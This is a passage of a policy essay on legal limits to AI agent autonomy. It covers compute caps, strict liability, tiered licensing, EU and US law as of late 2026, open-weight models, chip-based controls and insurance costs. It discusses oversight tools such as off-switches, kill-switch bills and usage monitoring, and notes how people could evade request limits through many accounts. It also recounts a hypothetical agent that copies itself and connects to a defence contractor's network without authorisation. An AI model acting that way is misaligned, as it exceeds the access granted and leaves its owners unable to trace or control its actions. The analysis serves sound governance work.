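A compute cap also doesn't keep an assistant bounded, because it doesn't measure autonomy. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem ran for 88 hours. Even at the speed limit, they would have used about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 3% of the total cap. If training the underlying model had left that much of the cap unused, the rule would have allowed the whole project, whether or not anyone supervised it.

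### Strict liability for the dangerous combination

Someone harmed by an AI system usually has to show that a company was at fault, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the system works. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to explosives and wild animals. Aguirre proposes strict liability for AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. A victim could sue the developer or the company hosting the model, but not its user. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and a judge could order a company to stop dangerous work before anyone was hurt.

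A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used little computing power. Aguirre's example of a weak system is a "capable and trustworthy but limited personal assistant".

That example is out of date. "Weak" means roughly below expert level at the system's intended tasks, and the leading models now perform at or above expert level on many of them. They are not narrow either. A passive system has to remain nearly unable to act alone "even under modest modification", which rules out any model that a short program can turn into an agent. An assistant built on a leading model would therefore have to qualify as controllable. The alternative is a smaller model, trained with at most a tenth of the computing the caps allow. This would give companies a good reason to build assistants on smaller models, though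 customers might notice that they are less capable.

Liability fails if nobody can work out who is responsible. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household that lets an AI agent speed up its internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one authorised the connection to the contractor.

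Arbel and colleagues propose "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AI systems would run. Each action would carry a digital certificate linking it to the corporation and so to its owners. The corporation would also hold its own money, and the risk of losing it would give the AI a reason to obey the law. A bounded assistant needs only the certificate, because it acts for one named person and its record of approvals shows who agreed to what. Running companies and controlling property would give AI far more independence than a bounded assistant has.

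Liability also fails if the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth €1 billion loses no more from a €100 billion disaster than from a €1 billion one. Aguirre himself concludes that liability is the wrong way to prevent very large harms and wants to use licences instead.

### Licences that depend on risk

His licensing scheme has five tiers. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

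| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | A safety case for some uses |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
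| 4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A national authority would decide which tier a system belongs in, based partly on what people could easily make it do. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong only in generality. A leading model of late 2026 would be strong in all three, so it would need approval before training began, even if its developer sold it only as an assistant.

An authority enforcing limits on AI assistants would have to judge properties that nobody can measure as exactly as computing power, and it would rely heavily on tests that developers understand better than it does. It might also be set up too late, since the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

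### The law in December 2026

None of these tools is in force. The closest thing to a legal limit on autonomy is the AI Act's human oversight duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

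The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment of July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original deadline for the sensitive uses was August 2026. Even once the duty applies, an agent that runs someone's inbox and pays their bills will generally fall outside it, however independent the agent is. Aguirre adds that the Act is hard to enforce against American firms, exempts military AI and doesn't forbid developing AGI.

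On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: each company sets up internal controls, a team inside the company checks them, an outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee oversees the arrangement. The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

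The accord also says that models should not hack into other systems, but it sets no limit on how capable or independent they may be, so an auditor could approve an agent that never asks its user anything. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition warned Senate leaders in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

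*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the three main AI bills before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

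| Measure | Status | Limits autonomy? | Limits capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU oversight duty | Law, applies from December 2027 | Yes, in high-risk uses | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No | Only if the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | No | Indirectly, through approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, if the regulator requires human oversight | Yes, if the regulator limits its growth |

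The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Aguirre wants. It would let the regulator set "levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues point out that the regulator could effectively ban fully automated AI research, the use Narayanan most wants to regulate. But these powers apply to the development of leading models, so they might not stop a finished agent from paying the translator's bills without asking.

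Most of the Act would also not take effect for 18 months, though an emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. If the length of task that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in those 18 months. Models that can now do a week's work would then be able to do 32 weeks' work.

Other American measures are blunter or milder. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois already have laws on leading models, but these cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the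 Frontier*, 2026).

### Models that anyone can download

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the leaders. Suppose the lag is six months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leading models can finish tasks about

2<sup>6/3.6</sup> ≈ 3.2 times as long.

When the leading models can do a 40-hour week of work, open models can do about 13 hours of it, which is more than enough to run someone's correspondence and bank account without permission. Governments cannot use the law to recall the copies of open models that people already have.

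Aguirre would hold open models to the same safety tests as other models and have regulators assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. He also wants dangerous projects stopped before training, since a finished model may leak or be stolen. These measures could work for future models, but most of the best open models come from China, so American or European law alone would not reach their developers.

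Governments can regulate large-scale use of existing models. One agent on a home computer uses far too little computing power to exceed any cap, but a company that runs agents for a million customers needs a data centre, a bank account and usually a registered business. Tax authorities similarly miss a good deal of casual cash work but can audit large employers. That level of enforcement would be enough to make bounded assistants the normal product, but not to stop a terrorist, who needs only one copy of a model.

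### Passive models that others turn into agents

Aguirre counts a model as autonomous if people can easily make it so, because a regulator that judged a model only by how its developer sells it would miss what others can build with it. But under this definition nearly every capable general model is autonomous, so a developer's care in building an assistant doesn't change how the model is classified.

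Regulators could instead hold responsible whoever turns the model into an agent. The AI Act already does something similar. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's legal duties. For example, a shop that connected a general chatbot to its hiring software would have to provide the human oversight itself.

Providers that run models on their own computers can also watch for agents. A person may ask a chatbot 50 questions in a day, while a program that calls a model in a loop may make thousands of requests. The provider could require proof of identity above some limit. However, people could spread their requests over many accounts, and the limit wouldn't apply to models they download and run themselves.

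Chips are of limited help here because they can count operations but can't detect whether a person approved the resulting payment. It would be better for the bank to check for approval, and for companies that evade the check to be held liable.

### Rivalry between companies

A binding rule would ease the pressure of competition, as the two-pilot rule does for airlines. But AI companies help write the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. If a company known for its concern about safety lobbies for weak rules, its less cautious rivals are unlikely to ask for stricter rules.

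Companies have less influence over a rule if voters care about it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

### Rivalry between states

States have no common government to hold them to a limit, so an agreement has to serve each state's interests. Aguirre thinks the United States and China must each decide that superintelligence would be bad for them, because neither could control it. He notes that armies have chosen not to build cloned soldiers, though they probably could. Attempts to stop a major power from developing something it badly wants have a much worse record.

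A state that expects its rival to keep an agreement still gains by cheating if

*G* > *q* × *V* + *d* × *S*

A government gains from cheating if *G* > *qV* + *dS*, where *G* is the advantage it hopes to win, *q* is the chance that its own project ends in catastrophe, *V* is what it would lose in one, *d* is the chance that others catch it cheating, and *S* is the penalty. Suppose *G* is 10, *V* is 100 and *q* is 5%. The expected loss from catastrophe is then 5, half the gain. If the penalty is 8, cheating is still worthwhile with a 50% chance of getting caught, but not with a 75% chance. A government that thinks its scientists can control superintelligence will put *q* near zero, and then only inspection and penalties can deter it.

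Controls built into chips could make cheating easier to detect. One method establishes where a chip is. An inspector's computer sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the computer measures the delay *t*. Since no signal travels faster than light, whose speed is *c*, the distance to the chip is at most

*c* × *t* / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip look further away than it is, but it can look nearer only if somebody has copied its key. This would help detect smuggling. In early December 2026, Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China.

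Chips could also be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Or they could stop after a set amount of computing unless someone renews their licence. Aguirre suggests that renewal could require signatures from several parties. If these were governments, no single country could switch off another's data centres. Such controls are feasible because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips.

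The controls would not cover older chips that lack the necessary features, and a country shut out of the market would have more reason to build its own chip factories. Politics is a larger obstacle. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China moving further apart. Aguirre's plan allows for other countries refusing to join, since the United States would begin with a pause that it could then lift.

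Limits on AI assistants depend less on an international treaty than a ban on superintelligence does. A country that bans superintelligence on its own can still be harmed if another country builds it. But France could require AI agents to ask before they spend a French customer's money, whatever China does, because French banks would carry out the payments. French firms might lose some business to foreign competitors that automate more, which is a reason to apply limits to consumer services first and factories later.

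### Liability and insurance without a ban

Governments can also make independent agents more expensive without forbidding them. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company that lets an agent act alone can therefore still be held liable for harm the agent causes, although the victim has to prove the other elements of the claim.

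The EU goes further for some harms. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must show that the product was defective. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the translator if her assistant paid the wrong person.

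A company can be held liable for an accident even when a human was supposed to be supervising its system. In August 2025, a Miami jury decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. Verdicts like this give companies a reason to build in firm limits instead of relying on warnings to pay attention.

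Insurance could turn such risks into a price that customers see. Suppose an agent with free use of the translator's bank account has a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing her €100,000. The expected loss is

0.002 × €100,000 = €200 a year.

Her bounded assistant can pay out at most €3,500 in a week. If it goes wrong as often as the independent agent and she notices within the week, the expected loss is €7, so her insurance should cost about €193 less. But if approvals take her an hour a month and she values her time at €40 an hour, they take up €480 worth of her time a year, so she would still be better off with the independent agent. The bounded assistant is cheaper only if the chance of disaster is above roughly 1 in 200.

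Insurers have another reason to prefer firm limits. A fault in one widely used model could affect every customer in the same week. An insurer with a million customers like the translator could lose up to €3.5 billion that week if their assistants are bounded, and up to €100 billion if they are not. Few insurers would cover the larger loss at any price a customer would pay.

Some insurers have so far responded by withdrawing cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. The clauses don't distinguish between an agent with full access to a company's accounts and an assistant that drafts letters. To charge less for the assistant, insurers would need claims records that show what each system was allowed to do.
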